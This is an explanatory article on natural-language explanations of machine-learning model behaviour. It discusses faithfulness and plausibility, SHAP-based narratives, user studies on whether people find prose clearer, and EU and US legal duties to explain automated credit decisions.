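# Natural language explanations of model behaviour for stakeholders, failure reports and fine-tuning

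## What is a natural language explanation of a model's behaviour?

A natural language explanation is a free-text account of why a machine-learning model gave an output, or of how the model tends to behave. The model might classify X-rays, or it might be a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers write or generate these explanations for stakeholders (the people who use a model, oversee it or are affected by its decisions), for reports on where a model fails, and for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen data or feedback.

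The name for these explanations is not quite settled. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of explanation datasets, prefer "free-text explanation" and define it as a textual justification that is not confined to the words, or even the medium, of the input. In their example, one sentence describes a race dog running on a track and another describes the same dog running around his yard. The two count as a contradiction, and the explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. A highlight, which marks the important words in the input, could not have supplied that fact because neither sentence contains it.

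### One patient, four texts

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions of patients and asked them to predict whether each patient had heart disease and to explain the prediction in detail. One description concerns a man between 40 and 50 whose chest pain is non-anginal, meaning unlike the pain that a poor blood supply to the heart typically causes. His blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and resting ECG are normal, and exercise does not bring on angina. His ST segment, a stretch of the ECG trace that doctors read for signs of poor blood supply, is flat. The model predicted no heart disease. Its explanation lists the type of pain and the exercise result as reassuring, and his sex and age as pointing somewhat towards disease. According to the explanation, a flat ST segment can accompany poor blood supply, but is weak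 evidence on its own beside so many normal findings.

A feature attribution of the same decision would be a list of numbers, one for each feature of the patient. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each adds. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. For feature *i* the value is

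$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset without *i*, and *f(S)* is the prediction from the features in *S* alone. In words: add blood pressure to every possible combination of the other features, record how far the prediction moves each time, and take a weighted average. The values for all features then sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one, as *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) sets out. With invented numbers, suppose that the average predicted risk is 0.45 and this man's is 0.20. SHAP has to distribute −0.25. It might give −0.14 to the type of pain, −0.12 to the exercise result, −0.04 to blood pressure, +0.06 to the ST segment, +0.04 to his sex and −0.05 to everything else.

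Anyone with access to the model can recompute those numbers, but not the prose. However, a doctor can't learn from the +0.06 that the ST segment would have mattered more if the other features had had different values. Mayne and colleagues make the general point that SHAP assumes a linear structure, whereas a sentence can express how one feature depends on another.

For a model that reads chest X-rays, the usual aid is a saliency map, an image overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the prediction. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) produced both saliency maps and prose explanations from the same X-ray model. The map shows where the important regions are, and the prose can add what is there, how large or severe it is and how certain the finding is.

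Prose about a model takes other forms too. The first text in the table below condenses the explanation from Mayne and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one decision | "Heart disease is unlikely: the chest pain is non-anginal and exercise brings on no angina." | One patient |
| Description of a failure mode | "The model often misses heart disease in women over 60 whose chest pain is non-anginal." | A recurring kind of case |
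| Agent's report | "I removed 14 records with no cholesterol value, retrained the classifier on the other 280 and tested it on 60 new patients. It got 47 right. I did not compare men with women." | Work already done |
| Written feedback | "The answer leans on normal blood pressure and passes over the flat ST segment. Weigh the ST segment before deciding." | A faulty output and its repair |

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, for instance by running code. An agent's report describes its actions more than its reasons. Written feedback, also called a critique, states what is wrong with an output but does not necessarily explain why the model produced it. A strict definition of "explanation" would exclude both, but they belong here because a reader or a training procedure relies on them as free-text accounts of the model's behaviour.

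### From bird captions to prompts

Early medical diagnosis programs could explain their conclusions, but they ran on hand-written rules and needed experts to supply the explanations. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) instead trained a neural network to write explanations, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five descriptive sentences. For a western grebe, the desired explanation cites "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". The eye matters because a plain description of a large bird with a white neck and black back would also fit a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained the network to write sentences that both resembled the human descriptions and allowed a separate classifier to identify the species.

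"Generating Visual Explanations" distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An "introspection" explanation describes how the network arrived at its output, for example through the high activation of some filter. A "justification" explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output. The paper focuses on justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. The people who wrote the training sentences were only describing birds. A sentence about a red eye could therefore be true of the photograph and typical of the species even if the classifier had relied on the water in the background.

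For text, the starting point was *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset built on an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Camburu and colleagues paid 6,325 online workers to write down why the label holds. For example, a pair in which an adult "holds a stick" and an adult walks away "empty-handed" is labelled a contradiction, and the explanation is that holding a stick implies using hands. Workers first had to highlight the words they thought essential and then use at least half of them in the explanation. Even so, the final error rate was 9.62 per cent, and for entailment it was 19.55 per cent, largely because workers gave one reason where the pair needed several. The workers were shown the correct label and explained why it was right, without any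 model being involved.

By 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović could list 65 datasets with highlights, free text or more structured explanations, and human annotators had produced over 90 per cent of them. Large language models made this labour unnecessary for many purposes. The explanation of the heart patient, for example, came from a prompt that asked for one, without a dataset of cardiologists' reasons. Kayser and colleagues still used specialised data, training their X-ray model on explanations from real radiology reports. But getting a fluent explanation of nearly any output now takes only one more line in the prompt, and there is usually no human-written reference to check it against.

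### What the text covers, who writes it, and when

Most of these datasets contain explanations of single predictions, which researchers often call "local". *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, contrasts them with "global" explanations, which describe behaviour beyond the neighbourhood of one input. The boundary is not firm, because an explanation of the man's result that cites his non-anginal pain gives the reader reason to expect the same treatment for the next patient with such pain. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) hold that a good explanation should show how the model handles inputs the reader has not yet seen. The failure-mode description in the table makes an explicit general claim, which one patient cannot confirm or refute.

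It also matters who writes the explanation. A self-explanation is one that the model writes about its own behaviour. A second model or a person can also write an explanation from the outside, using only the first model's inputs and outputs. The style of an explanation reveals little about who wrote it. For example, Mayne and colleagues labelled the heart explanation "Doctor's Explanation" when they passed it to another model as part of their test, and the prose is consistent with that label.

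Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanations should not be called explanations. When a user asks a language model why it produced an output, the model runs again and generates a reply that suits the question, one token (roughly a word) at a time. According to Sarkar, this second run does not give the model access to the parameters or internal activations behind the first output, so the reply cannot report them. He argues that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not help, because the explanation is still only more output. He proposes calling the result an "exoplanation". SHAP values and saliency maps differ because software computes them from the model itself.

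The argument is a good reason not to read a self-explanation as a literal record of the mechanism, but it is less decisive about whether the explanation carries any information about the model. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, so a tendency to give weight to chest pain might well affect both. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations from all 18 models in their study helped other models predict the explaining model's answers, which would be surprising if the explanations contained no information about that model.

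An explanation can be written before or after the answer, and Camburu and colleagues tried both orders. In "predict-and-explain", the model chooses a label and then writes a reason for it. In "explain-then-predict", one network writes the explanation and a second network predicts the label from that explanation alone. In the heart patient example, an explanation written after the answer "no" justifies a decision already made, while one written first can still affect the decision. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that many language models produce before an answer, follows the second order, though its original purpose was to improve answers.

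However, an explanation written before the answer does not necessarily influence it. Camburu's second network received only the explanation as input, but a language model that writes out its reasoning about the heart patient also has the full description in its input when it answers, so it can reach "no" without using that reasoning. Sun (2026) therefore warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a coherent chain of thought may be a rationalisation after the fact.

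### Convincing, faithful, correct, predictive

People who call an explanation good often mean different things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. Suppose the model answers "no" for the man in his forties and "yes" for a patient who differs only in age. An explanation that discusses chest pain and blood pressure but never mentions age may convince cardiologists, even though it omits a factor that determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the model's reasons matter a great deal. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's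 actual reasoning.

A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes, and they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of giving a yes or no.

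Kayser and colleagues add explanation correctness, which is whether the factual statements in an explanation are true of the case, regardless of what the model did. They had three radiologists rate it on a seven-point scale. The statement that normal cholesterol reduces the likelihood of clogged arteries is correct, but it is unfaithful as an account of the model's reasons if the model would have given the same answer at any cholesterol level. Conversely, "A flat ST segment rules out heart disease" is medically wrong, but it is faithful if the model treats flat ST segments that way, and it would help an engineer who has to repair the model.

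A correct explanation also does not imply a correct answer. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested on the heart data were right between 47.7 and 61.0 per cent of the time, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Many true remarks about cholesterol and chest pain must therefore have accompanied wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues call wrong advice with a highly rated explanation "misleading", and right advice with a poorly rated explanation "confusing".

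The last quality is simulatability, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, define as the extent to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. Mayne and colleagues paired the heart patient with a second man who differs only in having high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol. The explanation for the first man ranks normal blood pressure third and normal cholesterol fourth among the important factors, behind the type of pain and the exercise result. A reader could reasonably predict "no" again, because the two main reasons still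 hold, or "yes", because two of the others no longer do.

Such predictions need a baseline because an observer may guess the output from the patient's description alone. The explanation may also reveal the answer, a problem that Hase and colleagues call leakage. In e-SNLI, a network that saw only the human-written explanation, without either sentence of the pair, predicted the correct label 96.83 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Counterfactual tests also make leakage less likely, since the original answer may not apply to the changed input.

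Mayne and colleagues treat success at counterfactual prediction as a test of faithfulness. The test is sensible, but an explanation can have one without the other. A researcher who had only tabulated a model's answers might write that it outputs "no" for almost everyone under 50. If the pattern held, readers could predict the answers very well but would still know nothing about how the model reaches them. Conversely, "the overall profile is reassuring" is plausible and perhaps true, but it doesn't help readers predict what the model would do if the man's blood pressure rose.

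### Three uses, three tests

Which of these qualities matters depends on what the text is for. The heart explanation should help a doctor decide whether to accept the verdict. Researchers can test this by giving doctors a mixture of right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow each. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and a very plausible explanation may well increase it. Good results would not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though they have nothing to do with the system's reasoning.

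A failure report has to be accurate, whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. We can check the claim about women over 60 by comparing the model's error rate on new patients who fit that description with its error rate on everyone else. We can check the agent's report against the record of its work, which shows how many rows it deleted, how many patients it tested, and how many it got right.

Written feedback has to produce a better model. To test this, developers can train one copy of the model with the feedback and another without it, then compare the two on patients that neither has seen. The critique about the ST segment could pass even if its explanation of the original error is wrong, as long as the copy trained on it diagnoses more patients correctly than the other copy.

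## Why use prose with stakeholders, and do they find it clearer?

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) invites readers to turn a SHAP chart of a model's prediction into an explanation for a loan applicant (XAI is short for explainable AI). The applicant, taken from a German credit dataset, is a 27-year-old man who asks a bank for 750 Deutsche Marks to pay for his education. He is unemployed, rents his home, has overdrawn his account and has less than 100 marks in savings. From 20 such features, the model predicts that he is not creditworthy. Martens, Hinns and colleagues write that many data scientists struggle to turn such a chart into an explanation. They have to decide which of the 20 features to mention and how to connect them.

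The applicant wants to know why the bank refused him and whether he can do anything about it. He needs the answer in plain language, which European data protection law also calls for. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model, so she needs to see whether it gave weight to anything she knows is irrelevant or out of date. Her manager is responsible for thousands of such decisions, so a description of the applicants the model tends to misjudge would be more useful to him than an explanation of one refusal. An auditor needs that description too, with the figures to check it. A developer repairing the model can use details that would only confuse the applicant, such as the exact contribution of each feature.

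Martens and colleagues think that researchers have often built explanations to suit their own needs, which are closer to the developer's than to the loan applicant's. Prose is meant to correct this, but a paragraph about one refused loan mainly helps the applicant and the loan officer, and does little for the manager or the auditor. The user studies below tested prose on lay people, doctors, data scientists and students, so they provide little evidence about managers or auditors.

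### What doctors and policy researchers asked for

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them already used SHAP, LIME or similar tools. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate which features mattered. The interviewees usually looked at the five to eight features that most influenced a prediction, and 21 also checked whether certain features counted for or against it.

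They wanted to keep feature attributions. All 26 liked getting some understanding of a deep learning model, and 21 liked seeing the direction of each feature's effect. But they disliked that the explanation ended there. Twenty-five complained that they could not hold a conversation with it, 24 that they could not follow up, and 23 that they could not ask their own questions. Twenty-four brought up dialogue before the interviewers did, so the interviewers probably did not give them the idea.

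Nearly as many people, 24 of the 26, disliked having no way to tell whether an explanation was right. One said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" The worry is reasonable, since only 11 understood the technical details of LIME and none understood the workings of any other method they used. Twenty-four wanted a dialogue system to state how accurate its explanations were. Twenty-one disliked the lack of explanations for subgroups of cases, which are close to what the bank's manager and auditor need.

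The interviews are good evidence of what experienced users found missing, but none of the participants tried a dialogue system. They imagined one that answers follow-up questions in real time and reports its own accuracy. A fixed paragraph about the loan applicant can do neither. It answers no more questions than the chart did, and it may be harder to check.

### From numbers to sentences

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns SHAP values into short narratives. Its two parts, a narrator and a grader, both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the paper's example, a model has predicted the price of a house. Ordinary software first computes the SHAP values, picks the features with the largest contributions in either direction, and writes each one on a line with its name, value and contribution. The first line gives a living area of 2,090 square feet and a contribution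 of 16,382.07, and the next gives a second-floor area of 983 square feet and a contribution of 16,216.99.

The narrator's prompt contains this list, a note on how to read it, a sentence of context ("The ML model predicts house prices") and an instruction to write a human-readable narrative. The context indicates that the contributions are in dollars. A user can also include a few narratives in the preferred style. The narrator has no access to the house-price model, or to any information about the house beyond these two lines.

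A sound narrative would read, "The model's estimate for this house is about $16,400 higher because of its 2,090 square feet of living area and about $16,200 higher because of its 983-square-foot second floor." Every figure comes from the list, and "because" refers only to the model's calculation.

Even this sentence needs careful reading. The $16,200 is a share of the gap between this estimate and the average one. In the sample narrative in *Explingo*, the "presence" of a second floor adds about that much to the price, so a buyer could easily but wrongly conclude that the estimate would fall by $16,200 if the house lost its second floor.

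A narrative can also include unsupported causes: "The model's estimate for this house is about $16,400 higher because families moving to the area compete for homes with 2,090 square feet of living space, and about $16,200 higher because its second floor of 983 square feet gives children their own bedrooms." The figures are still right, but nothing in the list concerns families, children or bedrooms, so the narrator has no basis for saying that any of them affected the estimate.

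The grader is supposed to catch bad narratives before anyone reads them. It scores four qualities:

| Quality | What the grader looks for | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the values, contributions and directions match the SHAP list? | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | Does the narrative include every feature, with its value and direction? | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | Does the style match the user's examples? | 0 to 4 | 1 |
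| Conciseness | How long is the narrative for the number of features? | 0 to 4 | 1 |

The weights let each quality contribute up to 4 points to a total of 16. GPT-4o gives the first three scores, five times over, and the system takes the average. Conciseness is plain arithmetic. If *L* is the number of words, *F* the number of features and *L*<sub>max</sub> the longest acceptable number of words per feature, a narrative gets 4 points when *L* is at most *F L*<sub>max</sub> and none when *L* is at least twice that. In between, the score is

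$$4 \times \left(2 - \frac{L}{F\,L_{\max}}\right)$$

Suppose we allow 20 words per feature, or 40 for the house. The sound narrative has 32 words and scores 4 for length. The narrative about families has 43 words and scores 4 × (2 − 43/40) = 3.7. It also contains every feature, value and direction, so it can score full marks for completeness. Unless its accuracy score drops, it loses 0.3 points out of 16 for inventing two causes.

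We do not know whether the accuracy score would drop. Zytek and colleagues tested the grader on 50 narratives that people had already labelled, and it agreed with the labels on 48 of them (96 per cent). Sixteen of the narratives were inaccurate, eight with a wrong value and eight with a wrong direction, but none had an invented cause. The researchers had revised the grader's instructions against these 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95 per cent, so agreement would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

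They then used the grader to score 2,197 narratives about houses, students, mushrooms and PDF files. With the basic prompt and no style examples, the narratives got full marks for accuracy and completeness, but only 2.47 out of 4 for fluency and 0.85 for conciseness. Adding one handwritten example raised fluency to 3.62 and conciseness to 3.75, but accuracy fell to 3.29. The best overall result, with accuracy at 3.80, came from using one handwritten example and three generated ones that had already passed the grader.

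Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors in grading rather than in the narration. The grader gave a zero to a correct sentence about a mushroom's odour and gills. It may also have marked down phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about typical file sizes.

For deployment, Zytek and colleagues suggest showing the user the ordinary chart when an explanation scores below a set minimum. This is a sensible safeguard against wrong numbers, but it would not protect a house buyer from a well-written paragraph about families unless the grader could recognise that the families had been added.

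### Where the extra causes come from

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate attribution scores in sentences, from narratives, which connect the features to the decision through cause and effect. By this definition a narrative must include causes, so a narrator that adds them may only be following its prompt.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, told their narrator to suggest why each feature might have contributed as it did, and they call each suggestion an "assumption". In their example, a model predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match. The SHAP table shows that a large number of fouls lowers the predicted chance, and the narrative adds that people do not generally appreciate aggressive play. This is a reasonable explanation, but nothing in the table supports or contradicts it.

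They therefore check a narrative in two ways. Another language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value, which software compares with the SHAP table. If a narrator put the second floor ahead of the living area in the house example, both ranks would be wrong while both directions were still right. For the assumptions there is no table to consult, so they try perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text:

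$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. For the language model Llama-3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so the measure can flag some absurd assumptions.

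However, perplexity at best tests whether a cause is believable. "Families compete for large homes" would probably score well because it is an ordinary thing to say, but the explanation presents it as the reason for this model's estimate. An assumption like this may still help a reader who doesn't know why fouls or floor space would matter, but the text should mark it as background knowledge, separate from what the SHAP values support.

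The difference matters more in medicine. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, used GPT-4o to explain a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests and demographic data. One patient's level of GGT, a liver enzyme, was 392.2, which raised the predicted risk by 0.20. The generated text adds that the level might point to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". Alcohol can raise GGT, but the text gives no information about this patient's drinking, and he could easily mistake the remark for one of the model's results about him.

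Narrators also make copying errors. In the story that Martens and colleagues print for the loan applicant, he lives in his own house, although the input lists his housing as "rent". The error may come from another entry, which lists real estate as his property. The applicant would notice the mistake at once, but a manager who read only the story would not. Newer language models probably make fewer of these errors than GPT-4, which wrote this story, but even a better model would have no evidence for a cause that is missing from its input.

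### What people prefer

In a pilot study reported in *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) showed 20 people narratives and bar charts of the same SHAP values, for predictions about houses and students. Twelve preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and four had no preference. Eleven found the narratives easier to understand, and five found the charts easier. If the 16 people with an overall preference had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

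Participants liked reading the narratives much more than the charts, but felt only slightly better informed about the model. On a scale from 1 to 5, the narratives averaged 4.55 for being "clear and understandable" and the charts 3.57. For sufficient detail, the averages were 4.17 and 2.99. The gap was smallest, at 4.44 to 4.07, when people rated whether they understood how the algorithm worked. The charts were ordinary bar charts, but the researchers had rated 180 generated narratives themselves and shown participants the best ones, so an everyday user would typically get a worse narrative than the participants saw.

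Martens and colleagues report that 66 lay readers found stories written from SHAP values convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases. The readers saw a list of features and a story, and answered whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They did not see a chart, so the result is not evidence that prose is more convincing than a chart. The instructions for writing the stories also asked for a plausible, fluent story and disclosed whether the prediction was correct, which a bank would not know when deciding on a loan.

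A separate survey used photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. In one, the classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, but the label changed when software blurred the cloud behind the lighthouse. The generated explanation was that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows that the cloud affected the classification, but not that any resemblance to a trail was the reason.

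Eighty-two people wrote their own explanations for such mistakes and compared them with the generated ones. They judged the generated story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 per cent of cases. When the stories came from a language model that was given no information from the blurring test, the figure was still 66.8 per cent. How convincing readers find a story is therefore a poor guide to whether it has any connection to what the classifier did.

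The 36 data scientists in another of the surveys did see the SHAP values and the plot as well as the story, and they were more reserved. They found the stories convincing in 77.8 per cent of cases. Only 38.9 per cent said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7 per cent expected the stories to do so for a general audience. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". Six thought the stories added little to the plot. One thought stories would help word a rejection to a customer, as the bank has to do in the loan example.

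The largest of these comparisons, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), concerns fake product reviews. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot a fake. The interviewees looked for cues such as details of real experience and a believable emotional tone. The researchers then built these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its verdict. For comparison, software highlighted the words that had most influenced a different classifier. The researchers showed 166 people both kinds of explanation side by side for six reviews. The prose did better on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

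The result is less likely to be due to chance with 166 participants than in the pilot with 20. But the prose and the highlighted words differed in more than format. They came from different classifiers, and only the prose drew on the cues that the interviewees had found meaningful. A fairer test of prose would have put the highlighted words into sentences, or highlighted the passages that ChatGPT cited.

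Naveed and colleagues say that their prompt does not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and that they do not claim prose is better in general. An explanation in familiar terms may be enough for a shopper in a hurry, but it would be much less useful to an auditor who had to find out what the classifier relied on. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the greater trust and persuasiveness did no harm here. The study cannot show what would happen if the classification were wrong.

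### What people understand

Dwiyanti and colleagues come a little closer to measuring understanding. They asked five lay people and two doctors to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they thought they had understood three explanations of the liver model. The lay people's average was 1.55 for SHAP charts alone, 2.64 for charts with a generic text and 3.28 for charts with a text that explained the blood tests in terms suited to the reader. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. The lay people gained more, but even their highest average was barely above the middle of the scale.

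The doctors said they could interpret the charts without help and preferred short texts. But there were only two doctors, so one person's mood on the day could change the average considerably. In this study the text always accompanied a chart, so the ratings support adding prose to charts but don't show whether prose could replace them.

People can also be wrong about how much they have understood. Of these studies, only the fourth survey by Martens and colleagues tested whether readers understood more from prose than from a chart. They asked 68 people to play a bank employee and answer questions about the credit model's predictions. Each person did four tasks with a story and the same four with a SHAP plot:

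| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons for the assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Select the statement that matches the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make a credit decision (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The 50-point gap in choosing a summary is less impressive than it looks, because the narrator was instructed to end every story with one. The loan applicant's story, for example, closes by naming his account status, employment, savings and credit amount as the deciding factors. Someone with the story could match its last lines to one of the options, while someone with the plot had to compose a summary first. A ready-made summary is convenient for a busy reader, but the task tests reading more than insight into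 the model.

Predicting the effect of a change, a form of counterfactual simulation, is a much better test because the answer is not written in the story. On this test, stories led plots by 16.2 percentage points, or 11 people out of 68. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect an advantage for stories. A two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

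Each question also concerned a different loan applicant, so a story about an easy case may have been compared with a plot of a hard one. With only one case per task and format, the results cannot separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the case. Showing the same applicant to some people as a story, to others as a plot and to a third group as both would have separated them. It would also have shown whether prose works better as a replacement for the plot or as an addition to it.

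People took 10.6 per cent longer to answer questions about the stories than about the plots. Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time is worthwhile, because people who spent longer on a story were more often right, while they found no significant effect for plots. But the estimated gain in accuracy per second was almost the same, at 0.00059 for stories and 0.00061 for plots. The plot estimate was just less certain, so the comparison gives no reason to think that extra time improves accuracy more with stories.

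*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that deals with harder material, the internal workings of a language model with seven billion parameters. ELIA shows its analyses as interactive charts, and a second model that can read images writes a prose explanation beside them. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. On average, novices with language models got 95 per cent right, those with intermediate experience 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent.

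Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers for people with little experience. The scores are compatible with that, but they would look the same if the questions had been easy for computer science students. The study didn't test a version of ELIA without the prose, so we can't tell what the students would have scored from the charts alone. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant, but experience may still have helped quite a lot, because with 18 people the correlation would have had to reach about 0.47 to be significant.

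The students' opinions of the three pages are perhaps more informative than their scores. All three pages had generated explanations, but students still found the heatmap of influential words confusing, and its median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study. An interactive three-dimensional plot on another page received a median of 5 for clarity. Since both charts came with prose, the presence of prose alone can't explain the difference, and it wasn't enough to make the heatmap easy to read.

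## What do laws require to be explained or reported in words?

Some laws require a company to explain an automated decision to the person it affects, and others require it to report serious failures to an authority. These duties call for different texts because a refused customer needs to understand one decision well enough to dispute it, while an authority needs to find out what went wrong and whether it could happen again.

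### What a refused customer can ask for

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Austrian customer, CK, whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract. The operator refused because software at Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

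The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In most such cases they can also contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. But a right to an explanation appears only in the GDPR's preamble, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the right existed.

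The court held that the company had to explain to CK "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, because she could hardly contest a rating without understanding the reasons for it. According to the judgment, a complex formula such as an algorithm is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation.

The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that the company might meet this requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the loan applicant in the German credit data, "The model would have approved your loan if you had had 500 marks in savings instead of less than 100." (The 500 is invented.) A SHAP chart does not contain this information, as the example of the house's second floor showed. To write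 the sentence truthfully, the bank would have to run the model again with other amounts of savings.

The judgment does not require prose, and the GDPR's preamble allows visual aids where appropriate, so a chart with a clear commentary might comply. But a bank that sent the applicant an unexplained SHAP chart would be taking a risk, since he would have to work out what the bars meant.

CK also couldn't tell whether the company's account was true, and better wording would not have solved that. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company considers such information a trade secret, or if it includes other people's data, the company must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which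 decides how much the customer may see.

This division of labour is sensible because the customer gets a short explanation, and someone with the time and expertise can compare it with the formula and the records. It also means that a convincing paragraph about why phone companies turn people down would not be enough unless it described what the software did with CK's data.

### When a person makes the final decision

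The GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose loan officer looked at the model's output and then made the decision herself. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act is meant for such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

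Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, at least formally. In July 2026 the European Union published the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act and postpones parts of it, but not Article 86. It did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Under the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, those rules apply to credit models and the other systems in the same list only from 2 December 2027.

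A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. The applicant could reply that the Omnibus lists exactly what it postpones, and that Article 86 is not on the list. The applicant could add that the stated reasons for the delay, late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities, have little to do with explaining a loan decision. The omission of Article 86 favours the applicant, but a court may have to settle the question.

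American law requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell him that he can request them. The lender can't just say that he failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. It must give the reasons it actually used, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against him. A short list such as "insufficient savings; unemployed" could therefore satisfy the American rule, and a lender could produce it from a feature attribution with hardly any prose. The list would probably not meet the European standard, because it doesn't explain how the model used either fact.

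### What legal experts made of the charts

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR to judge explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts acted as a bank's legal consultant, and the explanations were for a customer who was an ordinary member of the public. The model was trained on a corrected version of the credit data that includes our loan applicant.

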